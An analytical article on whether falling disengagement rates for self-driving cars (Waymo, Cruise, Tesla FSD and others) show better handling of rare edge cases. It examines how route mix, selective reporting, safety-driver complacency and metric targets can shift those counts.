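# Edge cases in autonomous driving: do falling disengagement rates show better handling of rare situations?

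## What did Waymo claim, and what do its terms mean?

In self-driving car development, an edge case is a situation so unusual that a human driver meets it about once in a lifetime, or never. Engineers have plenty of ordinary traffic to learn from but very few edge cases, which a driverless car must still handle. This scarcity also makes it hard to measure how well a car handles them. Every year, California published the number of times that automated driving in test cars had to stop because of a fault or a danger. These events are officially called disengagements.

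In February 2019 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, drew a conclusion about edge cases from its disengagement rate. In a post titled "An update on Waymo disengagements in California", it reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles of automated driving in 2018, or one every 11,017 miles. The rate for 2017 had been 0.18, or one every 5,595 miles. Waymo described the same change as both a 50% fall in the disengagement rate and a 96% rise in miles per disengagement. Its test mileage in California more than tripled, from 352,000 miles to 1.2 million, so the number of disengagements rose even though the rate fell. The 2017 figures work out at 63 disengagements, and Techwire gave 114 for 2018.

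Waymo then wrote that the lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better at recognizing and handling" many kinds of situations, including edge cases, in the cities where it had been testing. It described edge cases as unusual situations that a driver might see "only once (or never) in a lifetime of driving".

"Shows" is a strong word, and Waymo is more careful in the rest of the post. It wanted people to look at "a wider array of data points beyond disengagements alone", and pointed to its 10 million miles on public roads across the country and its 7 billion miles in simulation. It also expected more disengagements whenever it moved into new territory or taught the cars new skills, and called these "actually a good thing", because each one exposes a problem that engineers can solve. This weakens the claim, because if seeking out harder driving can raise a company's rate while its cars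 improve, a falling rate may only mean that the cars met fewer difficulties. Waymo did not report how much of its 2018 driving took place in unfamiliar areas.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the figures, was even more cautious. It wrote in a press release that month that the reports were not intended for comparing companies or for reaching "broad conclusions on technological capabilities" (California DMV, 2019).

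### A test car and its safety driver

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits. The driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and deciding how to respond to what is there. According to Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), the company's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software uses their readings to identify the objects around the car, predicts where each will go, and picks a path and speed.

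A company testing an autonomous driving system usually puts a safety driver behind the wheel, a trained person who watches the system drive and takes control when needed. A takeover is any occasion when a human in the car takes control from the system, whether or not anyone reports it. The system can also initiate the handover itself. Waymo (2016) told the DMV that when its system detected a fault requiring an immediate handover, it alerted the safety driver with a sound and a visual signal, and the driver took control after 0.90 seconds on average.

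Many takeovers have little to do with danger. Waymo told its safety drivers to take control if they had any doubt about safety, and also to make the ride more comfortable or keep traffic flowing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which the car detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and begins to slow down. The safety driver judges that the pedestrian does not mean to cross, takes control, and resumes the original speed. The most serious takeovers prevent a crash. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, put several grades between these extremes, such as a car that weaves out of its lane when nobody is near enough to be hurt.

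To tell these apart, engineers use a what-if replay, which simulates what the car would have done had the human not taken over. They start it from the car's recorded position and speed and let the driving software continue from there. They then check whether the car's path would have crossed anyone else's and, if so, model how the other driver or pedestrian might have reacted. Schwall and colleagues found no contact in more than 99.9% of the replays of Waymo's 2019 driving around Phoenix. All five authors worked for Waymo, and they call such simulations informative but not definitive, since nobody knows for certain how the other people would have behaved.

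Waymo also runs cars with no human inside who can take over. The miles these cars drive are called driverless miles, and they produce no takeovers to count. A driverless car may have remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere give it advice when it signals for help. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a person at a distance steers or brakes in real time.

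### Operating limits

Each self-driving system is approved only for certain roads, speeds, weather and hours. The industry calls these operating limits the "operational design domain". As an example of very narrow limits, Waymo described a single fixed route on slow public streets, in daylight and mild weather. Waymo itself aimed to cover everyday city driving, day and night, including in light to moderate rain. Its software would not plan a route outside the mapped area, and the car was supposed to stop safely and wait if a sudden snowstorm hit. According to Schwall and colleagues, driverless cars in Phoenix could drive at any hour on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, but not in heavy rain or dust storms.

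Every disengagement rate therefore applies only to the roads and conditions in which the car was driven. A car that stays off the road during dust storms has no disengagements in them, so its rate doesn't show how it would drive in one.

### What California counted

Takeovers and disengagements are easy to confuse, and Waymo's own posts add to the confusion. *The world's longest and toughest ongoing driving test* (2018), the Waymo post that announced the 2017 rate, describes a disengagement as any occasion on which a test driver takes manual control from a car in autonomous mode. The pedestrian example above would count as a disengagement under that description, but not under the state's rule.

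The rule was section 227.50 of the state's regulations, whose text is in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. It applied until 2026, when the state removed the reporting duty, as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms. A disengagement was "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" in either of two circumstances:

- "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected";
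- "when the safe operation of the vehicle requires" that the test driver disengage the system and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle".

For driverless cars, a separate clause covered deactivations required for safety. Each company had to report its monthly mileage and describe every disengagement in plain language, including its cause, the type of road, and whether the person or the system started it. The reporting year ran from December to November, so "2018" in Waymo's post means December 2017 through November 2018.

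Waymo's published rate depends heavily on which disengagements count as ones that safety "requires". Waymo wrote in its 2016 filing that its cars switched in and out of automated driving many times a day, which added up to "many thousands" of disengagements a year. It reported 124 of them. This was not improper, since the DMV had said, in a passage Waymo quoted, that it did not want companies to report every common or routine disengagement. But the published rate covers only a small part of all takeovers, and somebody at the company had to judge which ones to include.

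### Rare, infrequent, and the long tail

An edge case, or rare situation, is one that a human driver meets about once in a lifetime of driving, or never. In a passage quoted in Communications of the ACM, Waymo described staging some for its cars, including people jumping out of canvas bags or portable toilets at the roadside and skateboarders lying on their boards. It estimated that a car might have to drive hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads to encounter such situations.

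An infrequent situation takes up few miles but is familiar to most drivers, such as a stopped school bus, a lane closed by cones, or an ambulance coming up behind with its siren on. Waymo's 2017 report treated these as a normal part of driving. It described cameras that could pick out school buses and construction zones, microphones that could detect a siren hundreds of feet away, and software that would slow the car early if a closed lane was about to push a cyclist into its path. The line between infrequent and rare is not sharp. Some people meet a wrong-way driver twice in their lives, and most probably never do. The difference still matters for testing, because engineers can list the infrequent situations in advance, look up what the law requires in each, and rehearse them as often as they like, but nobody has a complete list of the rare ones.

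People in the industry call that open-endedness the long tail, meaning the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together may be common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation and a driver meets each of them on average once in fifty years. That driver would meet a rare situation about twenty times a year, and seldom the same kind twice. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that the term had no clear definition and usually referred to the problem of handling "seemingly endless low-probability safety-critical driving scenarios". That usage is narrower in one way, because it covers only situations that affect safety. It may leave out rare but harmless ones, such as a man in a dinosaur costume waiting quietly at a crossing.

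Waymo's filings did not sort disengagements by rarity. Of the 124 in its 2016 report, Waymo attributed 51 to a "software discrepancy", 30 to an unwanted manoeuvre by the car, and 20 to a "perception discrepancy". Construction zones, emergency vehicles and debris on the road accounted for two each. Most of these labels describe what went wrong inside the system. A perception discrepancy might have involved a skateboarder lying flat on his board or a badly parked van, and the label doesn't show which.

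### Three statements in one

Waymo's sentence about edge cases runs together three statements that need different evidence:

1. The system fails less often per mile.
2. The system fails less often in rare situations.
3. The system will also do better in rare situations that it has not yet met.

A little notation makes the gap between them visible. For each kind of situation $i$, let $e_i$ be the car's exposure, meaning how often it meets that kind of situation per 1,000 miles, and let $p_i$ be the share of those meetings that end in a disengagement. The disengagement rate is then

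$$D = \sum_i e_i \, p_i$$

California's reports gave $D$. The first statement is that $D$ has fallen, at least if disengagements are a fair count of failures. The second is that $p_i$ has fallen for the kinds of situation where $e_i$ is very small. The third is that $p_i$ has fallen even for kinds that have never come up in testing.

$D$ is a sum, so it can halve even if the terms for rare situations don't change. Waymo's 2017 rate amounts to 18 disengagements per 100,000 miles. Suppose, for illustration, that 17 of those happened in ordinary or infrequent situations and one in a rare situation. If engineers eliminated nine of the 17 but not the rare one, the rate would fall to 9 per 100,000 miles, the improvement that Waymo announced. If they instead eliminated only the rare one, the rate would fall to 17, a change that few people would notice.

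Still, there is a reasonable argument for inferring the second statement from the first. The same software handles both common and rare situations. If it has become better at noticing person-sized objects moving toward the road, that should help with a jogger and also with somebody who climbs out of a canvas bag. On this view, everyday failures are a sample of the system's general weaknesses, so a fall in their number is some evidence that it handles rare situations better too. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the engineers fixed general weaknesses or particular ones, which the disengagement rate doesn't show.

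The third statement needs more support, though Waymo's practice of creating simulated variations of what its cars encounter provides some. Waymo described how its engineers rebuilt in simulation an intersection in Mesa, Arizona, where cars turn left on a flashing yellow arrow. They then varied the speed of oncoming traffic and the timing of the lights, and added motorcycles and zigzagging joggers. This turned one real encounter into thousands of simulated ones. But these are all variations on a left turn, so they prepare a car for situations similar to one it has already met. Waymo also forecast that disengagements would occur as it entered new territory, which suggests that it did not expect everything its cars had learned to apply there.

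"Getting better" compares Waymo's 2018 cars with its 2017 cars, and none of the three statements compares the cars with people. That would require a human benchmark, meaning the crash rate or behaviour of human drivers in comparable conditions. A car could improve on all three counts and still handle the man in the canvas bag worse than an ordinary driver would. A falling disengagement rate is also not a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

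## What can make takeovers fall apart from better driving?

The formula in the previous section had a single term, $p_i$, for the share of a car's meetings with a given kind of situation that end in a disengagement. That term lumps together how the car drives, what the safety driver does about it, and what the company puts in its report. With these separated, the formula becomes

$$D = \sum_i e_i \, m_i \, h_i \, r_i + u$$

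$D$ is still the disengagement rate and $e_i$ the car's exposure to situation $i$. The other letters are new:

- $m_i$ is the chance that the system mishandles the situation;
- $h_i$ is the chance that the human steps in when it does;
- $r_i$ is the chance that the company reports that takeover;
- $u$ is the rate of reported takeovers that nobody needed, because the system was coping.

When the system detects its own fault and hands back control, the human has to take over, so $h_i$ is then 1.

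Suppose a car comes up to a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles and mishandles it one time in 20. If the safety driver catches nine in ten of those mistakes and the company reports two-thirds of the takeovers, school buses add 0.03 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Halving any of these four rates would halve that figure, but only a lower $m_i$, the share of encounters the car mishandles, would mean the car had become better at handling school buses.

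Waymo's 2019 post took a fall in $D$ to mean that $m_i$ had fallen. That may have been right, but a fall in the other factors can also lower $D$.

### Where the cars drive

In November 2017 Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, gave reporters rides through San Francisco. On one 2.2-mile ride, the car's sensors detected 117 people, 129 cars and four bicycles, Sage (2017) reported for Reuters in *Taco truck halts GM autonomous car's cruise through city streets*. Few suburban rides of that length would give a car as many chances to make a mistake. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, told the reporters that urban environments were as much as 46 times more complex than suburban ones. He had a reason to stress the difference, since Waymo, his main rival, was about to launch a taxi service in suburban Phoenix, but urban environments are clearly more complex.

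A much smaller ratio than Vogt's is enough to halve a disengagement rate. Take a company whose cars have 0.40 disengagements per 1,000 miles in the city and 0.05 in the suburbs (both figures invented), and suppose that it moves much of its testing out of the city without changing the software:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| City share of miles | 37% | 11% |
| City contribution (0.40 × city share) | 0.148 | 0.044 |
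| Suburban contribution (0.05 × suburban share) | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Waymo reported these two rates for 2017 and 2018. In the example, the cars drive equally well in both years in every situation, common or rare.

The same arithmetic can hide real progress. If the company halved both rates, to 0.20 and 0.025, but did 88% of its driving in the city, it would still report 0.18, and readers would conclude that the cars had not improved.

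Starsky Robotics, which developed self-driving trucks, acknowledged in a HackerNoon article that the roughly 1,100 highway miles from Houston to Phoenix would surely be easier to accumulate than 1,100 miles inside a city such as New York. It also wrote that a company could claim very long runs without a disengagement by engaging its system only where the system did well. Such a claim would be true but nearly useless to an outsider.

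Outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened at Waymo, because California's reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. The Robot Report noted that six of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017 occurred on highways, but without the highway mileage, we can't judge whether that is a good record. Waymo's driving in the state fell by about 45% in 2017, as the company shifted its testing to Phoenix, then rose steeply in 2018. With swings that large, the mix of streets probably changed too, though the totals don't show whether it became easier or harder.

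There is some evidence that the industry's mix of test driving changes from year to year. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analysed California's 2022 and 2023 reports for a US Department of Transportation research centre. They found that about 60% of disengagements happened on ordinary streets rather than highways and freeways in 2022, and about 24% in 2023. The 2022 figure is uncertain because the locations in their table don't account for about a fifth of that year's disengagements. Companies also joined and left the programme between the two years. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that one year's test miles resemble the next year's.

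Route mix can explain only a limited drop. *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018) puts Waymo's 2015 rate at 0.8, so the rate fell about ninefold in three years. With the invented rates above, even a complete switch from city to suburban driving would cut the total only eightfold, and Waymo made no such switch. Much of the three-year decline was therefore probably real improvement. But a change of streets alone could have produced the halving in 2018, which Waymo cited as evidence about edge cases.

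### What companies leave out

The taco truck in Sage's headline had stopped in the Cruise car's lane so that construction workers could buy lunch. The car waited behind it for more than a minute, until the safety driver disengaged the system and took the wheel.

Cruise's annual report to California did not include the taco truck takeover. In *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up*, industry analyst Niedermeyer (2018) found at least four takeovers that outsiders had witnessed but Cruise had not listed. On the same day, another Cruise car, carrying a Wired reporter, stopped behind a bus. Two days later there were two more long hesitations, which Morgan Stanley described in a research letter. None of the four involved imminent danger.

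Niedermeyer inferred that Cruise did not consider these failures because the cars were still planning a response when the humans took over. His article is an opinion column that doesn't give Cruise's side, but his explanation fits the wording of the state's rule. A car stopped behind a lunch queue has arguably not failed, and safety doesn't require anyone to take "immediate" control of it, so Cruise may have complied with the rule as written.

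Stopping and waiting is a natural response for a cautious car that doesn't understand what is in front of it. If such stops aren't counted, a company's rate can look excellent while its cars get stuck whenever something odd blocks the lane, which makes the count less useful as evidence about unusual situations.

The four missing takeovers also happened in November, the month whose disengagement rate a Cruise spokesperson singled out, comparing it to a drive from San Francisco to Detroit and back "in dense traffic the entire time". Bigelow calculated that Cruise had one disengagement every 395 miles in the first three months of the 2017 reporting year. In the last three, September to November, it reported 12 in 62,689 miles, or one every 5,224. Adding the four missing takeovers changes that to one every 3,918 miles, and this includes only the omitted takeovers that happened in front of a reporter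 or an analyst.

Unreported takeovers would account for the whole improvement only if Cruise had left out nearly 150 in those three months, and four sightings don't establish that. A change of city doesn't explain the improvement either, since Cruise drove more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles that year in San Francisco. Bigelow also pointed out that Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements in both September and October, but this doesn't necessarily count against Cruise, because other people can run into a car that is driving correctly. The four cases do show that the published count could miss the kind of failure a passenger would notice.

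Khan and colleagues wrote that each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement, and that Waymo left out takeovers when its what-if replay indicated that nothing bad would have happened. This filter is reasonable, but it makes the published rate depend on the simulator. If engineers changed the simulator's assumptions about how pedestrians react, or accepted narrower misses, $r_i$ would change, and so would the published rate.

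### What happens when the count becomes a target

Journalists ranked companies by disengagement rate every year, and investors read the rankings. A company could improve its position by choosing easier streets, counting borderline cases leniently, or encouraging its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. None of this requires cheating. When an engineer can honestly classify an event either way, and one way makes the company look better, the count will tend to fall.

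This happened at Starsky. Early in its development, the company had a big status board with miles per disengagement at the centre, and managers made it clear that the number mattered to investors. The number improved over the next few weeks. Then the chief technology officer went out with the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had stopped taking over unless the truck was endangering other traffic, believing that this helped the company. In the formula, $h_i$ had dropped while $m_i$ had not changed.

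This is one company's account of one truck, and it includes no figures. It is still a good example, because Starsky had no reason to invent a story in which its own data were wrong, and the people misled were Starsky's managers, who knew far more about their trucks than any reader of a state report.

The same pressures work against companies that do the right thing. If a company retrains its safety drivers to step in earlier, its disengagement rate will probably rise, just as Waymo expected its own to rise in new territory. Bosch, the German car-parts maker, for example, reported 598 disengagements in 1,454 miles in 2017, or about one every two and a half miles, which made it look thousands of times worse than Waymo. A spokesperson told Bigelow that Bosch was using its three cars in California to develop future systems rather than for endurance runs, and that its engineers were concentrating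 on edge cases.

Bosch may have been making excuses. But if its explanation is true, it undermines the inference from disengagement rates to the handling of edge cases more directly than any argument about suburbs does. Deliberately seeking out edge cases is a sensible way to get better at them, but it makes $e_i$ very large in the situations where $m_i$ is highest, so a company that wanted its disengagement rate to fall would do better to avoid them.

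### Who takes control, and why

Khan and colleagues found that human drivers initiated 89% of the 8,216 disengagements in the 2022 reports and 84% of the 6,562 in the 2023 reports. They wrote that in many of these cases, safety drivers acted out of an abundance of caution.

The 86% shows how heavily the count depends on human judgement, through $h_i$ when the system has made a mistake and through $u$ when it hasn't. It does not mean that the humans were usually wrong to take over, since a safety driver who brakes for a child the car has failed to see also initiates a disengagement. Suppose a company's safety drivers become less jumpy over a year as they get used to the car. They stop taking over for pedestrians who turn out to be waiting at the kerb, so $u$ falls and the disengagement rate falls with it. Some of that drop reflects the drivers' justified trust in how the car handles ordinary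 traffic. But it is still a change in the drivers, and it has little to do with how the car handles rare situations, such as a skateboarder lying on their board.

Apple submitted about 73% of the 2022 disengagements and 49% of those for 2023, so the average also largely reflects how Apple instructed its drivers and what it chose to report. An earlier study, summarised by Khan and colleagues, covered September 2014 to November 2018 and found that humans initiated 75% of the disengagements it analysed. The researchers first excluded about 147,000 of nearly 160,000 reports, all from two companies, because every human takeover in them was labelled only "operator takeover".

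The written descriptions don't help much to show which takeovers were needed. In the two years that Khan and colleagues studied, companies used only 542 distinct descriptions for 14,778 disengagements. A reader of the reports can't tell which disengagements prevented a crash.

### Attention fades when failures are rare

Having to correct a car every few minutes keeps a safety driver alert. The job gets harder as the car gets better, because a driver who has watched it drive well for weeks has little reason to expect that the next minute will be different.

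Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target, a task modelled on airport luggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

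Searching pictures differs from driving, but there is also evidence from cars. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues asked 76 people to supervise cars that drove themselves almost perfectly around a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle in its lane, and 21 people crashed into it. They had been watching the road and had seen the obstacle, but they expected the car to deal with it.

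So $h_i$ tends to fall when $m_i$ does, and the disengagement rate then overstates the improvement. If a car makes half as many mistakes but its safety driver catches 80% of them instead of 95%, takeovers fall by 58%. The effect should be strongest for rare situations, where the driver has had no recent reminder that the car can fail.

The best-known case of a safety driver who did not step in is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car driving itself at night hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver looked back at the road about one second before the impact.

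The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its safety drivers poorly and for doing too little to prevent "automation complacency", the loss of vigilance in people who supervise a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

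If Herzberg had crossed a few seconds sooner, there would have been no crash and no takeover, even with the same system error and the same inattentive driver. Uber's takeover count would have been the same as if the car had driven perfectly.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Waymo. The Tempe crash involved a driver with a phone and a company with weak supervision, and it would be unfair to assume the same everywhere. Waymo's safety drivers probably weren't missing many dangerous mistakes in California in 2017, because that would have led to more crashes than Bigelow's figure of one every 88,136 miles. The mistakes that go uncounted because drivers' attention has faded are more likely to be ones that did no harm at the time, but these make up most of what engineers could learn from.

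### Tesla's intervention counts

People still draw Waymo's inference, but mostly about a different kind of product. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and navigates, but it requires the owner, an ordinary customer rather than a trained safety driver, to watch the road and stay ready to take over.

In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a chart showing that the latest version of FSD went 724 highway miles between critical interventions, more than eight times the previous version's 85. "This is what exponential improvement looks like," he wrote. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, checked the source of the data and found that the city figure had only nearly doubled, from 21 miles to 40. The older version's highway average also included builds from before Tesla replaced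 its hand-written highway software with a neural network, which made the improvement look larger than it was.

Musk's chart used data from the FSD Community Tracker, a website where Tesla owners volunteer records of their drives. According to Electrek, Tesla had set itself a target of roughly three times as many miles between necessary interventions but had never released an official figure for those miles. On the tracker, a disengagement is critical if the driver had to act for safety, for example to avoid an accident or to stop the car from running a red light. If the car only chose the wrong lane, the disengagement is non-critical. Owners classify their own disengagements.

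*The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a detailed analysis on a personal blog, gives the tracker's newest figure as about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement for version 14 of FSD, as of June 2026. It gives 395 miles for the best-documented build of version 13. If the figures are comparable, that is a fivefold improvement.

The blog's title refers to a sharp drop earlier in the year in city miles per critical disengagement. The figure had reached 9,300 for the first release of version 14, then fell when Tesla gave about 1.5 million cars a free trial of the next release. One suspicion was that inexperienced new users were taking over more often. But excluding everyone with fewer than 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point for any version. The better explanation was that the 9,300 came from a handful of early users whose drives had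 unusually few critical disengagements.

The analysis also compared the same people on both versions, which helps control for differences between drivers. Only 17 testers had enough data for this. Twelve of them did at least as well on version 14 as on version 13, and the average share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points. This is consistent with an improvement but is weak evidence for a fivefold one. The volunteers also drive more in cities than typical customers do. About 62% of their miles are in cities, while only 37% of Tesla customers' FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on roads other than highways, according to Tesla's data.

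Those data come from *Article 39*, a dossier that Tesla prepared to win approval for FSD in Europe. Tesla cites "disengagement rate improvements", along with fewer minor collisions and growing mileage, as signs that the system is becoming safer and more reliable. Highway driving fell from 68% of FSD miles in 2024 to 63% in 2025, so the mix of roads became harder, if anything, and can't explain a lower rate. But the company acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situations, and that owners choose when to switch FSD on. An owner who knows that the car struggles at a certain junction can drive that part manually, and the data then won't show how FSD handles it.

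Tesla has also given owners a reason not to intervene. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* describes an on-screen display of how far the car has driven itself since the last human intervention. Taking the wheel ends the streak, even in an emergency, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*. David Moss, the owner in that headline, has since extended his streak past 25,000 miles. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reports that in one of his videos, the car drives over a massive pothole and past a do-not-enter sign without him intervening.

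Some owners stop the car in ways the counter doesn't register, such as pressing the park button or unbuckling the seat belt while moving. This resembles what happened at Starsky, but it involves many more drivers, and here the company itself built the status board into the car. The counter was introduced too late to explain much of the June figure, but it could inflate later ones.

Whether owners are also paying less attention is disputed. The Next Web reported that the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, has urged governments to take a precautionary approach to FSD because drivers may rely on it too much. According to Tesla's dossier, though, drivers using FSD on highways had a third as many fatigue events as people driving Teslas by hand. A cabin camera that watches the driver and triggers warnings probably helps. But drivers can be awake and still not be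 ready to act, like the people who crashed on the test track.

### Keeping everything else the same

Most of these objections are about comparing counts gathered under different conditions, which a company can avoid in its own testing. It can run last year's software and this year's on the same route, at the same hours, with the same instructions to the safety drivers. It can also avoid telling the drivers which version they have, and record every takeover instead of a selection. Exposure, human behaviour and reporting then stay roughly constant, so a lower count means the car makes fewer mistakes. Starsky, which criticized the measure, said it might still use miles per disengagement internally to compare versions under similar conditions.

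Even without such tests, a company can correct for route mix by publishing its city and suburban rates separately. In the table above, this would have shown that neither rate had changed. The company could also apply each year's rates to the same mix of streets, which would give 0.18 for both years and show no improvement.

Tesla's dossier describes partly controlled testing. Between June and November 2025, safety drivers repeatedly ran FSD on one fixed route in each of six European cities, including 184 runs in Barcelona and 32 in Copenhagen. Tesla divided each route into encounters with roundabouts, tram lines, stop signs and other features, and scored an encounter as a failure if the safety driver had to take over. FSD passed all 1,181 encounters with trams, 97.5% of those with traffic lights, and 92.9% of those with stop signs.

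This is far more informative than a single rate per 1,000 miles because it gives the number of encounters as well as the number of failures. It shows that the system did worse at stop signs than at tram lines, which an overall count would not show. The scores still depend on the judgement of safety drivers trained by Tesla, and on Tesla's decision about which takeovers were necessary. But if Tesla repeated the tests with the same people and rules, a higher pass rate would be good evidence of better driving on those routes.

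Waymo may well have had comparisons like this in 2018. If so, its engineers had better evidence that the cars had improved than anyone else could get from the number in its post.

Fixed routes have a drawback for testing edge cases, though. The 24 types of encounter in Tesla's results are things like crosswalks, bus stops and highway exits, which European drivers pass every day, although Tesla says its routes provide a density of edge cases that ordinary driving would take much longer to produce. Testers can't have a man jump out of a canvas bag on a public road during every run. Events that strange have to happen by chance, and the runs in all six cities total about 14,000 miles, roughly what one American driver covers in a year.

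## What did California's reports show, and why did the state stop requiring them?

Waymo's miles per disengagement kept rising for two years after its post about edge cases, from 11,017 in 2018 to almost 30,000 in 2020. The figure then fell by nearly three-quarters in one year and had only partly recovered by 2025.

The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, which tabulated the DMV's data. Those for 2021 come from IDTechEx, a market research firm, and dot.LA, a Los Angeles news site. The 2022 figure comes from *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*, a blog post by the chip designer EnSilica. The 2025 figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Consumer Watchdog also wrote that Waymo did better in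 2025 than in 2024, so the 2024 figure must be lower than the 2025 one. The table has no entry for 2023.

| Reporting year | Waymo's test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | over 1.4 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 8,000 |
| 2022 | | | 17,060 |
| 2024 | | | below 19,234 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

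Someone who applied the reasoning of Waymo's 2019 post to this table would conclude that the cars became much better at handling edge cases up to 2020, became much worse in 2021, and were still worse in 2025 than in 2020. Yet during those five years Waymo removed the safety drivers from much of its California fleet and began carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. It is unlikely to have done that if it believed its cars were getting worse.

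Waymo attributed the 2021 fall to its move to a new Jaguar-based vehicle, according to Brad Templeton's 2022 4brad post, *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. Templeton added that Waymo had also moved its testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, where driving is much more complex. IDTechEx attributed the fall to San Francisco's traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Because the car and the city changed together, as Templeton pointed out, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Some of the fall may have come from worse driving, since software tuned to one set of sensors can perform worse for a while on another.

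Waymo's figure more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, which supports the measure better than the earlier years do. The increase would be decent evidence of improvement if Waymo had kept testing similar cars on similar streets, but by 2025 the test miles probably involved a different kind of driving.

### What were the remaining test miles for?

By 2025 most of Waymo's driving in California was in its paid driverless service. Companies run such services under deployment permits and did not have to report disengagements for those cars, as California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) confirms. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have extended the reporting requirement to deployed cars from July 2025, but the exemption was still in place when the DMV published the 2025 figures. The 3.35 million miles in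 the table therefore include only Waymo's driving under its testing permits.

The total doesn't show what Waymo was testing, but the permit system gives a hint. Under the 2026 rules, a company that already tests driverless cars needs approval to add an area, road type or vehicle model, change its hours, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The California DMV explained that the company must first test with a safety driver under the new conditions. Waymo's 2025 testing predates those rules, but safety drivers are expensive, so a company with a driverless service will mostly use them where it isn't yet ready to do without them.

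As a company's cars improve, their best miles therefore drop out of the count. Suppose a company drives 500,000 test miles in districts its cars handle well, with one disengagement every 50,000 miles, and 100,000 in new territory, with one every 10,000. It reports 20 disengagements, or one every 30,000 miles. Five years later, it has taken the safety drivers out of the familiar districts, so it reports only on new territory, where its cars now go 19,000 miles between disengagements. That is almost twice as far as they went there before, but the published figure has fallen by more than a third.

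I made these numbers up to land near Waymo's for 2020 and 2025.

The actual figures fit both this explanation and a real decline in the driving, and the published totals aren't enough to distinguish them.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported 20 disengagements in 1.21 million miles, or one every 60,682 miles, about three times Waymo's average distance. Nuro, which supplies the driving system for a robotaxi Uber plans to run, reported 244 in 157,561 miles, or one every 646 miles, down from one every 2,044 in 2024. Consumer Watchdog cited the decline as a reason not to let Uber deploy the cars, but did not discuss its cause. The new robotaxi uses a Lucid car, so a change of vehicle may have affected Nuro's figure, as it did Waymo's in 2021.

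Nuro's figure still matters, because if safety drivers really need to step in every 646 miles, they should stay in the car, whatever the reason. Templeton thought that companies with low figures could be classed as immature projects, but that differences among those above roughly 2,000 miles per disengagement meant little. The reports were of some use for this coarse sorting, which has little to do with edge cases.

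### The companies turn against the measure

In February 2020 the DMV published the 2019 disengagement figures, and both leading companies had improved. Waymo responded on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights into the capabilities of the Waymo Driver" and does not distinguish its system from those of competitors, Claims Journal reported. A year earlier, Waymo (2019) had presented its lower rate as evidence that its cars were getting better at edge cases.

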